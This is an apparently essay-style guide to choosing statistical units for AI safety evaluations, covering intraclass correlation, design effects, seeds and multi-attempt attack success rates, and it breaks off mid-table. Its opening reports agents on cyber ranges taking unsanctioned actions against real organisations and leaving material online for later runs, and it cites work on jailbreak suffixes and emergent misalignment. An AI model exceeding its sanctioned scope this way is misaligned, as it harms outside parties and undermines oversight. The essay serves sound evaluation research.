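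In July 2026, AISI was running agents on two cyber ranges when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that some agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, which AISI had left open to them on purpose. AISI found no resulting harm. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
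|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

(AISI traces both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run, which leaves nine of the ten runs for Mythos 5.)

The count of 19 actions is the least useful figure for statistics. It has no denominator, because nobody can say how many actions the agents might have taken. An agent that persists in one plan for a day will also add to the count repeatedly. AISI says the 19 actions weren't separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. A confidence interval around "17 of 19" would therefore be a mistake, because it would treat each action as an independent test of which model misbehaves. The actions are evidence of what happened and how serious it was, but they can't be used to estimate a rate.

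Runs look like much better units because the evaluators started each one separately. Of the 122 runs, 10 is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. This figure mixes seven models in proportions that AISI chose for its own purposes, so it doesn't describe any particular model. For Mythos 5 alone, 9 of 43 runs is 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 runs is 3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 14.5%.

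These intervals assume that no run affected another, but AISI reported that one agent left material online for other agents working on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used it. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but the open internet still connected the runs. At least some of the ten runs were therefore not independent.

How much this matters depends on how many runs were linked. If we treat the runs as independent, Fisher's exact test, which is standard for comparing two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At the other extreme, suppose one Mythos 5 run started the behaviour and the other eight showed it only because of that run. Each model would then have one independent start, and these data would give no good reason to think that Mythos 5 is more likely to begin such behaviour.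 AISI's post doesn't report how many runs used the material. Someone with the logs could calculate the rate from only the runs that ended before the material appeared, since it can't have influenced them.

The runs also had a shared cause that a reader might want to exclude from the claim. AISI reports that in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. If these runs behaved alike because of the fault, they are weak evidence of how often correctly configured agents would do the same. AISI saw such behaviour in some runs with proper instructions too, so the fault doesn't explain all of it. A rate for properly configured runs should exclude the runs with the faulty prompt.

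For a claim about frontier models in general, the model is the right unit, and two of seven misbehaved. The exact interval for 2 of 7 is about 4% to 71%, and even this assumes that the seven were a random draw from such models and had equal chances to misbehave. They didn't have equal chances. The five models that didn't misbehave had 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model with a 1-in-35 chance of misbehaving per run would show nothing in nine runs about 77% of the time, so the absence of misbehavior here is weak evidence that a model is safe.

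Counting each challenge as one unit gives the smallest count. AISI's technical paper, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), reports 122 attempts on two challenges. A claim about cyber ranges in general would therefore rest on two units, and AISI's post doesn't divide the ten runs between them. The tests provide no units for a claim about agents in everyday use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". That claim needs no confidence interval, and dependence between the runs doesn't weaken it.

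### If everything is correlated

A broader search for shared causes would link all the results in an evaluation, because they come from the same model, team of test writers, judge and week. If any shared cause breaks independence, every evaluation has a sample size of one and nobody should report a confidence interval.

Economists often group, or cluster, results by state, school or firm when they compute standard errors, because results within a group resemble one another. Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argue that this resemblance isn't a sufficient reason. As Didenko and colleagues summarise the argument, the need for clustering depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatment. If she sampled a few schools from many and wants to generalise to all of them, she should cluster by school. If her data already include every school of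 interest and she sampled pupils within each, the schools won't change from one repeat of the study to the next, so the sampling gives her no reason to cluster by school, however much the pupils in each have in common.

The same distinction applies to the 40 cases. Suppose they reach the agent through four channels (email, shared files, web pages and calendar invitations), with ten cases in each. The attack has an 80% chance of succeeding on six email cases, three file cases and one web case, and no chance on the rest. The success rates by channel are then 48%, 24%, 8% and 0%, which average to 20%. On average, two results from the same channel are more likely to agree than two from different channels.

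If the agent has only these four channels, another draw of ten cases per channel would again include all four, so only the differences between cases within a channel add to the error. The standard error is then about 4.9 points. If the evaluator instead picked these four channels from dozens and wants to generalize to all of them, the channels are her units, and the same data give a standard error of about 10.6 points. An evaluator who clustered by channel in the first situation to be safe would report more than twice the uncertainty she has.

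This also means that using a single model isn't a problem here, since the agent is fixed in both the engineer's claim and the buyer's. A regulator who wanted to know about agents in general would need results from many of them.

Relying on a single team of test writers is a more serious worry, because most readers want to know about attacks by other people. One team's cases may share unnoticed habits, such as frequent use of fake invoices. Xu and colleagues built 20 settings with different properties and companies, but the dangerous step in every one is to upload application documents and pay an application fee. This shared step is not a problem for a claim about rental scams of this kind. But it would vary among scams in general, so the 20 results are not independent for a broader claim.

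If an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about all red teams but has cases from only one, she has a sample of one, because the team is the unit. No formula can produce a confidence interval from that sample, including those in "When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" (Abadie et al.). She can limit her claim to cases that this team would write, or she can ask four teams for ten cases each instead of asking one team for 40. Four teams are too few for a precise estimate, but they would show whether it matters who writes the attacks.

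## How counting at the wrong level narrows the interval

An evaluator who has identified the right unit can calculate how much too narrow the pooled interval is. The error depends on how strongly results from the same case agree and on how many results each case contributes. In the 40-case example, with moderate agreement, the 1,000 transcripts give the buyer only about as much information as 94 independent results.

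### Intraclass correlation and design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, measures agreement within a cluster, which is a group of results that share a cause. With cases as the clusters, it is

ρ = between-case variance / (between-case variance + within-case variance)

For yes/no results, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. The ICC is 0 if every case has the same success rate and 1 if every case either always succeeds or always fails. It equals the correlation between two runs of the same randomly drawn case. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time on a quarter of the cases and never on the rest, the ICC is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75.

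Suppose ρ is 0.4 instead, which is roughly its value if the attack works half the time on 16 of the 40 cases and never on the other 24.

Two runs of the same case have a covariance equal to the between-case variance, or ρp(1 − p). Each run shares its case with m − 1 others, so adding up the covariances over all n runs gives

Var(ASR) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The pooled variance formula, p(1 − p)/n, omits the design effect, which is how many times larger the true variance is than the formula's result. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally precise.

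With 25 runs per case and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.4 = 10.6, and the effective sample size is 1,000/10.6, or about 94. The standard error is √(0.16/94) = 0.041, so the buyer's margin is 8.1 points and her interval runs from 11.9% to 28.1%. The pooled margin was 2.5 points, and an interval that narrow would contain the true rate across all such cases only about 45% of the time, even though the evaluator would label it a 95% interval.

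The engineer's interval depends only on the within-case variance, which is 60% of the total, or 0.096. His standard error is √(0.096/1,000) = 0.0098 and his margin of error is 1.9 points, so the pooled interval is about 30% too wide for him.

As the number of runs per case grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of K/ρ, where K is the number of cases. Here the ceiling is 40/0.4 = 100, and the evaluator has nearly reached it. Four runs per case would have given her an effective sample size of 73, so the last 840 transcripts added the equivalent of about 21 independent results. If the cases are independent, the effective sample size can't be smaller than K, so an evaluator who doesn't know ρ can use K as a cautious count.

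The same reasoning covers cases that aren't independent. Suppose the 40 cases are really eight malicious emails in five versions each, and two runs of different versions of one email have a correlation of 0.3. Each run now has 24 partners from its own case and another 100 from the other four versions. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.3 = 40.6. That leaves about 25 effective results and a margin of 15.8 points, nearly twice the margin for independent cases. (With only eight emails, even this is somewhat too narrow, because the evaluator has to estimate the variance from so few of them.)

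### Estimating the ICC

An evaluator can estimate ρ from her own results if she ran each case at least twice. For each case, she multiplies the observed success rate by the failure rate. She averages these products over the cases and multiplies by m/(m − 1) to get the within-case variance. She then computes the variance of the 40 success rates and subtracts the within-case variance divided by m, to correct for noise from the limited number of runs. The result is the between-case variance.

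In the example, the products might average 0.092 and the 40 success rates might have a variance of 0.068. The within-case variance is then 0.092 × 25/24 = 0.096, and the between-case variance is 0.068 − 0.096/25 = 0.064. Their sum is 0.16, so ρ is 0.4. The subtraction changes little here because 25 runs per case leave little noise in each success rate. With two runs per case, skipping it would typically give a ρ of about 0.54 instead of 0.4.

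An ICC from one evaluation may not apply to another, even with the same cases, because it also depends on the system and its settings. In Miller's true-or-false example, the ICC is 1/3 at the normal temperature but 1 at temperature zero.

There are few published ICCs for attack evaluations, but 0.4 isn't an extreme assumption. The repeated coding runs in *Contain, Conform, Compare* imply an ICC of at least about 0.5, although an attack that depends on the agent happening to choose the right words could give much less consistent results.

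### Measured sizes of the error

Miller compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for agreement within a group of questions, on three question-and-answer benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, so each passage is a cluster. MGSM asks the same school maths problems in ten languages, so each problem and its translations form a cluster. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. On DROP, a naive 95% interval would contain the true score about 48% of the time. Miller tested Anthropic models available in 2024, and the ratios may differ for current systems.

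In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, the correct standard error was 2.93 times the pooled one, so the 400 runs gave about as much information as 47 independent results. At the true ICC of one third for their simulated tasks, pooling would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.7 with 20 runs per task and 5.8 with 100.

Even weak correlation within clusters can cause a large error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that safety benchmarks often contain many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With an ICC of 0.1, families of 10 prompts give a design effect of 1.9 and families of 25 give 3.4, so the effective sample size of a benchmark made of the larger families is about 29% of its prompt count.

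Grouping results by model can produce much larger clusters. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran 14,294 trials on 29 model endpoints to measure how often AI agents would call a tool to delete protected files. The confidence interval for the main measure was 4.5 times wider when Leong clustered by model than when Leong counted each trial separately.

We can put these results on one scale by squaring the ratio of the interval widths, which gives the design effect, and solving for the ICC. The table also includes Xu and colleagues' housing-scam conversations, for the model whose interval more than doubled when they resampled whole rental settings. The ICCs are approximate, partly because the formula assumes clusters of equal size.

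| Evaluation | Clusters | Results per cluster | Interval wider by a factor of | Design effect | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 1,045 passages | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 250 problems | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Housing scams, Llama 3.1 8B | 20 settings | 12 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Milletarì and Kundu's simulation | 20 tasks | 20 | 2.93 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| DROP | 588 passages | 16 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
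| Leong's file-deletion trials | 29 endpoints | 493 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.04 |

Leong's trials have the lowest ICC in the table but the largest design effect, because each endpoint contributes almost 500 results. An evaluator therefore has to multiply even a small correlation by the cluster size before deciding whether clustering can be ignored.

The ICC can also be slightly negative. It is about −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini in the housing-scam test, where resampling settings made the interval narrower.

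One published ICC is much higher than any of these and is probably a mistake. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 of the multiple-choice questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, their benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, from 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 questions per rule. They report an average ICC of 0.896 and a design effect of about 40, which would make the 5,180 questions equivalent to only about 130 independent ones.

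De Silva and colleagues' other results don't fit an ICC near 0.9. With an ICC that high, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right on most rules, but models scored exactly 0% or 100% in only 7.3% of rule-and-model pairs. For a model that is right 75% of the time, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.41 across rules, but they observed an average standard deviation of 0.222. The intervals they computed directly from the 118 rule averages were 3.2 times wider than the question-level intervals, while a design effect of 40 would make them more than six times wider.

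The observed spread and the rule-level intervals both point to an ICC of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of roughly 500. The published 0.9 appears instead to be the share of variance in the *rule averages* that comes from real differences between rules. With an ICC of 0.2, that share would be 0.92, because averaging 44 questions removes most of the noise. De Silva and colleagues are still right that rules are the units for a claim about new rules, and their rule-level intervals don't depend on the disputed ICC. But using 0.9 as the ICC in a design-effect formula would make an interval about twice as wide as it should be.

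### Three ways to mix levels

Pooling transcripts makes the interval too narrow by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. In the running example, that factor is 3.3.

An evaluator can make a worse mistake even if she starts by computing a success rate for each of the 40 cases. The standard deviation of those rates is 0.26 in the example, and dividing it by √40 gives the correct standard error of 0.041. If she divides by √1,000 instead, because the evaluation has 1,000 transcripts, she gets 0.008 and a margin of 1.6 points. This interval is even narrower than the engineer's, and it would contain the true rate for all such cases only about 30% of the time.

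This mistake counts the runs twice, first when averaging 25 runs makes each case's rate less noisy, and again when dividing by √1,000. The interval is too narrow by a factor of √25, or 5, whatever the ICC is, even if every case has the same success rate and pooling the runs would be harmless. The mistake can happen by accident when a spreadsheet repeats each case's average on all 25 of its rows and the evaluator runs a standard-error function down the column.

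The remaining way to mix levels distorts the rate itself, because the numerator comes from one level and the denominator from another. Suppose the attack succeeded at least once on 16 of the 40 cases, and in 200 of the 1,000 transcripts. The success rate is then 40% by case and 20% by transcript. An evaluator who divides the 16 broken cases by 1,000 transcripts gets 1.6%, which is neither rate and makes the system look safer than it is. This error is easier to miss than dividing 200 successful transcripts by 40 cases, which gives an impossible 500%.

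Anthropic's 2023 launch announcement, *Claude 2*, shows how easily a reader could make this mistake. It described an automated red-team test on a large set of harmful prompts and said the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. A claim like that needs a stated unit, because halving the share of harmful responses doesn't necessarily halve the share of prompts that produce at least one.

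According to Kaur, the model card for the same model reported that in 4 cases out of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for 1,640 in all. The rate per prompt is 4/328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 instead would give 0.24%, with an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%. That is a fifth of the rate per prompt, and the interval is about a fifth as wide.

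The rate per response is probably higher than 0.24% too. Kaur notes that the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate is 0.24% only if each flagged prompt produced exactly one harmful response, but according to Kaur, the card also reports that one of these prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses.

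Which rate matters depends on the claim. Kaur argues that a claim about deployment concerns responses, because responses are what users receive. If an attacker can ask the same thing five times, the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response is more relevant. For either rate, Kaur recommends reporting the count of harmful events and the sample size at the same level. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with the information about dependence needed to interpret it.

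### Dividing a budget between cases and runs

An evaluator can use the ICC to plan how many times to run each case. For the buyer's question, new cases are always more informative than reruns, but they take more work because someone has to write them, set up the agent's environment and check that the attack makes sense. A rerun takes only the model's computing time and the judge's work.

Let C be the cost of a case and c the cost of a run. With m runs per case, a budget B pays for K = B/(C + mc) cases. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

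Var(ASR) = p(1 − p)/B × (C + mc) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Multiplying out the last two factors leaves two terms that depend on m. One is mcρ, which grows with m because money spent on reruns can't pay for new cases. The other is C(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks because reruns reduce the noise in each case. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose a case costs ten times as much as a run, ρ is 0.4 and the success rate is 20%. The best number of runs per case is then √(10 × 1.5) ≈ 3.9, or about four. The table compares designs that each fit a budget equal to the cost of 500 runs, with standard errors in percentage points.

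| Runs per case | Cases | Transcripts | Correct standard error | Pooled standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 41 | 82 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 35 | 140 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 27 | 216 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 14 | 350 | 7.0 | 2.1 |

The design with 25 runs per case produces by far the most transcripts and the least precise answer to the buyer's question. But an evaluator who looked only at the pooled standard error would choose it, because it seems nearly three times as precise as running 45 cases once each. Counting at the wrong level can therefore lead her to collect worse data as well as misreport the data she has.

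She doesn't need to know ρ precisely, because anything from two to eight runs per case gives a standard error within 0.3 points of the minimum. If she guessed 0.2 when the true value was 0.4, the formula would give six runs and her standard error would be 5.1 points. If she guessed 0.8, it would give two runs and a standard error of 5.2 points. A small pilot, or an ICC from a similar evaluation, is enough for planning, but the final interval should use the variation in her own results.

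The cost ratio can matter more. With an ICC of 0.4, 25 runs per case is the best choice only if a case costs about 400 times as much as a run. A cyber range that takes engineers months to build might reach that ratio, unless each run also uses a lot of computing time. If an evaluator can draw on thousands of existing prompts, another case costs almost nothing. The formula then gives fewer than one run per case, so she should run as many different prompts as she can, once each. She might still repeat a few of them to estimate the ICC.

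She can also apply the formula one level up to decide how many versions of each malicious email to write. C is then the cost of inventing a new email, c is the cost of adding and running one more version, and ρ is the correlation between versions of the same email. If a new email costs four times as much as another version and ρ is 0.5, the best number is two versions per email. Writing five versions, as in the example, would be worthwhile only if a new email cost about 25 times as much as another version.

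The formula doesn't apply to the engineer's question, because his 40 cases already exist and he can spend his whole budget on reruns.

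## When a random seed is a unit and when it is not

Papers often report reruns as seeds, for example "20% ± 5% over 5 seeds". A random seed is a number that starts a program's random number generator, so the same program with the same seed makes the same "random" choices. A new seed changes those choices, which may control the wording of one reply or the whole training of a model. Depending on the claim, five seeds can therefore count as five units or add none.

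### What changes when the seed changes

| Seed of | What a new seed changes | What several seeds can support a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| The model's sampling | The words in each reply | This model on these cases |
| The test environment | Details of the situation, such as which emails fill the inbox | This model on these cases as those details vary |
| An attack optimiser | The attack text that the program finds | The attack method |
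| A training run | The trained model | The training recipe |
| An automated auditing tool ("seed instruction") | The case | This model on cases of this kind |

An automated auditing tool uses one language model to probe another. Its seed instruction is the short written brief the auditor starts from, such as "find out whether the agent hides its mistakes", not a random number. Twenty-five conversations from one brief are 25 runs of one case, even if the auditor probes differently each time.

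Sometimes a "seed" is a prompt used to generate a family of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, wrote "seed prompts" by hand, had a language model generate variations of them and kept 240 of the results. Variations of the same seed prompt may not be independent, because they share a source. The paper also uses "seed" to mean a random seed, with two training runs of each model.

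Whether an environment seed counts as a unit depends on what it changes. If the seed only shuffles the order of the emails in an inbox, runs with different seeds are still runs of one case. But if a program uses the seed to generate the user's task, the inbox and the location of the injection, each seed creates a new case.

Even "training seed" can be ambiguous, because a training recipe may involve chance at several stages. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studies how a model told to love cats can pass that preference to a second model trained on lists of numbers the first one generated. The seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the second model. Someone who generated the numbers once and trained five models on them would therefore miss most of the variation.

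### Five sweeps of the same 40 cases

Suppose the evaluator runs her 40 prompt-injection cases once with each of five sampling seeds. She has five sweeps and 200 transcripts. As before, the success rate is 20% and the ICC is 0.4. The result of each sweep has two parts:

ASR of a sweep = average θ of the 40 cases + chance variation in that sweep

Here θ is a case's true success rate. The average θ is the same in every sweep because the cases are the same, so it cancels when she compares sweeps. If she wrote 40 unusually easy cases, all five results would be too high by the same amount, and she couldn't detect this from the spread between them.

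The within-case variance is 0.096, so the standard deviation of one sweep's ASR is √(0.096/40), or 4.9 points. This is the "± 5%" in "20% ± 5% over 5 seeds". It describes how far a single sweep usually falls from the average of many sweeps, and it isn't a confidence interval. The standard error of the five-sweep average is 4.9/√5, or 2.2 points.

To turn that into a 95% interval, she needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, because five numbers give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The t distribution accounts for this, with a multiplier of 2.78 for five seeds and 4.30 for three. If she used 1.96, her "95%" interval would cover the true value about 88% of the time with five seeds and 81% with three.

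Her margin over seeds is therefore 2.78 × 2.2, or about 6 points. For the buyer, the two-term formula gives a variance of 0.064/40 + 0.096/200 and a margin of about 9 points. The table shows the results for other numbers of sweeps. Its last column gives the share of studies in which the interval over seeds would contain the true rate for all such cases.

| Sweeps | Typical margin over seeds | Margin for new cases | Coverage of the seed interval for new cases |
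|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 87% |
| 5 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 75% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 37% |

With three sweeps, the interval over seeds is wider than the buyer's, but only because three results give such an imprecise estimate of the spread between sweeps. Adding sweeps makes the interval a worse answer to her question, because it narrows around the average for these 40 cases.

The engineer can answer his question with the interval over seeds, but it wastes some of his data by reducing 200 results to five. If he instead measures the variance among the five runs of each case and pools it over the 40 cases, he gets a much steadier estimate of the within-case variance. His multiplier then falls to about 1.97, and his margin falls from 6.1 to 4.3 points.

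That calculation assumes that runs within a sweep are independent once the cases are fixed. They may be dependent if the evaluator rebuilds the test environment before each sweep, or if the provider updates the model between sweeps. All 40 results in a sweep would then share an environment build or model version, and the sweep would be the right unit even for the engineer.

Repeated sweeps measure what psychologists call test-retest reliability, which is how consistent a person's results are when they take the same test twice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) uses the term for consistency across independent runs of the same prompt. A test can have perfect test-retest reliability even if its selection of questions is unrepresentative.

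### How much reruns of the same prompt vary

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled the answers as refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

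Larsen also measured how often a single answer's label matched the majority label of the 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement was 92.5% across mixed temperatures, with an interval of 91.0% to 93.8%. When single answers were compared with the majority of five seeds at the same temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. All these figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single answer also counts toward the majority.

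A single answer per request gives the right average compliance rate per answer in expectation, even with a 7.5% chance of mislabelling each request. Some requests look safer than they are and others look less safe, so the overall rate isn't off by 7.5 points. Llama complied fully in 5.9% of its answers. Even if every answer were an independent draw, the compliance rate from one sweep of 876 requests would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points. Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That is a serious problem for judging whether a particular request is safe, but a small one for the average over a set this large.

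We can also roughly estimate the ICC from Larsen's figures. If we count partial help as a failure to refuse, an average of 96.8% of the 20 answers to a request fall on the same side, so the within-case variance is at most about 0.034. The total variance, calculated from the four models' refusal rates, is about 0.139, so the ICC is roughly 0.75 or higher. Each model gave 17,520 answers, but for a claim about new requests they are equivalent to at most about 1,200 independent ones. Even if a new request cost ten times as much as a rerun, the budget formula would give only about two runs per request.

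Some of the variation between seeds doesn't come from sampling. Even at temperature zero, the five answers from Qwen 2.5 7B were identical for only 17.6% of the requests. The judge also adds noise. It gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five answers were identical.

Larsen computes intervals over requests, so they apply to new requests only if the mix is similar. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found unstable labels for 89% of the 112 copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests, so a benchmark with fewer copyright requests could look much more stable. Larsen also used harmful requests with no attack text added, so the study doesn't show how stable jailbreak outcomes are.

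Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, 100 times each at temperature zero. Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of its 9,000 answers. Treating those answers as independent could make the confidence interval for new prompts up to ten times too narrow. Broadwater avoids this by resampling prompts, and cautions that uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if repeated answers are correlated.

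Broadwater mainly argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides differences between models. With three runs per prompt, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, and Gemma scored 0.978. With 100 runs, GPT-OSS-20B had a failure rate of 7.8%, and Gemma had a failure rate of 19.5%.

More repeats can't explain this gap, because they make an average more precise without changing its expected value. Part of the gap arises because the safety scale gives half credit to an answer that doesn't clearly refuse but isn't harmful, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. On the safety scale, the 100-run scores are about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma, still about 6.5 and 10 points below the three-run scores. Both differences are at least four standard errors of a three-run average. Some other difference between the two stages, perhaps in how the judge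 scored the answers, probably accounts for the rest.

The extra repeats revealed prompts that fail only occasionally, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. But running 90 prompts 100 times each provides little more evidence about a 91st prompt than running them a few times each.

### One attack string, one trained model

Changing the sampling seed redraws only the model's replies. A researcher has to generate the attack again to support a claim about an attack method, and retrain the model to support a claim about a training recipe.

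Some jailbreaks use an optimiser, a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Suppose a researcher runs the optimiser once, tries the resulting string on 500 requests and succeeds on 100. If the requests are independent, the 95% confidence interval of 16.5% to 23.5% is valid for this string on similar requests. But she has a sample of only one string from the attack method, so the 500 results can't show how well another string would work.

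Strings from the same method can differ greatly. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimised 1,200 strings separately and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The optimiser built each string for a single request, so some of this spread may come from that request rather than the seed. Either way, a researcher with one string can't tell whether it is typical of the method.

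If she instead ran the optimiser separately for each of the 500 requests and tried each string only on its own request, every result would involve a new string and a new request. She could then count 500 units for a claim about how well the method works on requests like these.

The same applies to training seeds. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, fine-tuned for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times, for 1,344 answers per model. The finance model gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time and the medical model 26.8%. The pooled intervals don't overlap, but even intervals that accounted for the shared prompts would describe only these models. A second finance model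 trained with a new seed might have a rate closer to the medical model's.

If S models trained with different seeds answer the same K questions, the variance of their average is

training variance / S + question variance / K + terms that shrink as S × K grows

With 10,000 answers from one fine-tuned model, S is 1. The large number of answers doesn't reduce the training variance, and the researcher can't estimate that variance, as with the single cyber range.

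Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and again on secure code for comparison, with two seeds each. They scored 720 answers from every trained model on a scale from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code with both seeds, and another three were significantly more misaligned with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 1.0 points with one seed and 2.1 with the other. A study with one seed could have found a significant effect or missed it for any of those three models, although one significant and one non-significant result don't prove that the seeds differ.

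Two seeds are also too few for a useful interval. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed differences of 3.06 and 4.42 points with two seeds, each highly significant when the answers are the units. When the training runs are the units, the t multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is 3.7 ± 8.6 points, which includes zero.

A researcher can reduce the margin by assuming that the spread between seeds is similar across models. If we pool the spread from the five models that showed a significant difference at least once, the margin falls to about 1.2 points. The effect for DeepSeek-V3.1 is then clearly above zero, and the 1.1-point effect for Qwen3-235B is borderline. This calculation is rough because those five models aren't a random selection and the spread may be larger where the effect is larger.

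Recent safety papers treat training seeds differently. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested a method for keeping models from learning unwanted behaviour when it is mixed with wanted behaviour in the training data. They trained three models per condition in each of six setups, each pairing a base model with two behaviours. Their 95% intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples both training seeds and evaluation questions, so the intervals include variation from both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) resamples only the evaluation items, so its intervals leave out variation from training.

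*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean of three runs. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the mean plus or minus one standard deviation over three seeds, and states that the order and selection of the training data varied. To get a 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average, a reader would need to multiply that standard deviation by about 2.5 (4.30/√3). With five seeds, the factor is about 1.2.

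Resampling seeds is the right approach, but three seeds are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval. Suppose training were the only source of variation in one setup. One resample in 27 (about 3.7%) would contain only the lowest result, and another one in 27 would contain only the highest. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the "95%" interval would run from the lowest result to the highest. Three draws all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this interval would contain the median only 75% of the time. The problem is smaller for the averages that Dymkiewicz and colleagues report over all six setups, because each average uses 18 trained models. Those intervals still apply only to the six setups they chose, not to new ones.

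Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive. Most of these training studies have only two or three seeds per condition, so readers should see the result for each seed alongside any interval.

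## Repeated attempts, adaptive campaigns and human attackers

An attacker who needs only one working attack can keep trying until something gets through. Many evaluators therefore report the share of cases on which an attack succeeds at least once in k attempts. All k attempts on a case then produce a single yes or no, so 40 cases with ten attempts each give 40 results, not 400. How precisely a reported success rate "within 100 attempts" estimates the rate for new cases depends mainly on how many cases the developer tested.

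### Success within k attempts

If each attempt on a case succeeds independently with probability θ, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − θ)^k

The evaluator doesn't know θ, but she can estimate this chance from N runs of the case, of which c succeeded. The standard estimator, which Milletarì and Kundu also use, is

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

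where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 5 successes in 25 runs and k = 10, the estimate is 1 − 184,756/3,268,760, or 94%.

Putting the observed rate of 20% in place of θ in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here, this shortcut gives 89%. If θ really is 0.2, the true figure is 89%, but c will vary from one evaluation to the next. Over those evaluations, the estimator above averages exactly 89%, while the shortcut averages about 84% because a low c lowers its estimate more than a high c raises it.

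The evaluator has to apply the estimator to each case and then average over the cases, rather than pool the runs first. Suppose θ is 0 for half the cases and 0.2 for the other half. The pooled rate of 0.1 would imply at least one success within ten attempts on 65% of cases. The true figure is 45%, because attacks never succeed on the first half and succeed within ten attempts on 89% of the second. Pooling overestimates the rate of at least one success in k attempts whenever cases differ and k is more than 1, since it treats successes on weak cases as if they could have happened on any case.

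The table shows three sets of 40 cases that all have the same 20% success rate per transcript.

| Success rates of the 40 cases | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every case | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.6% |
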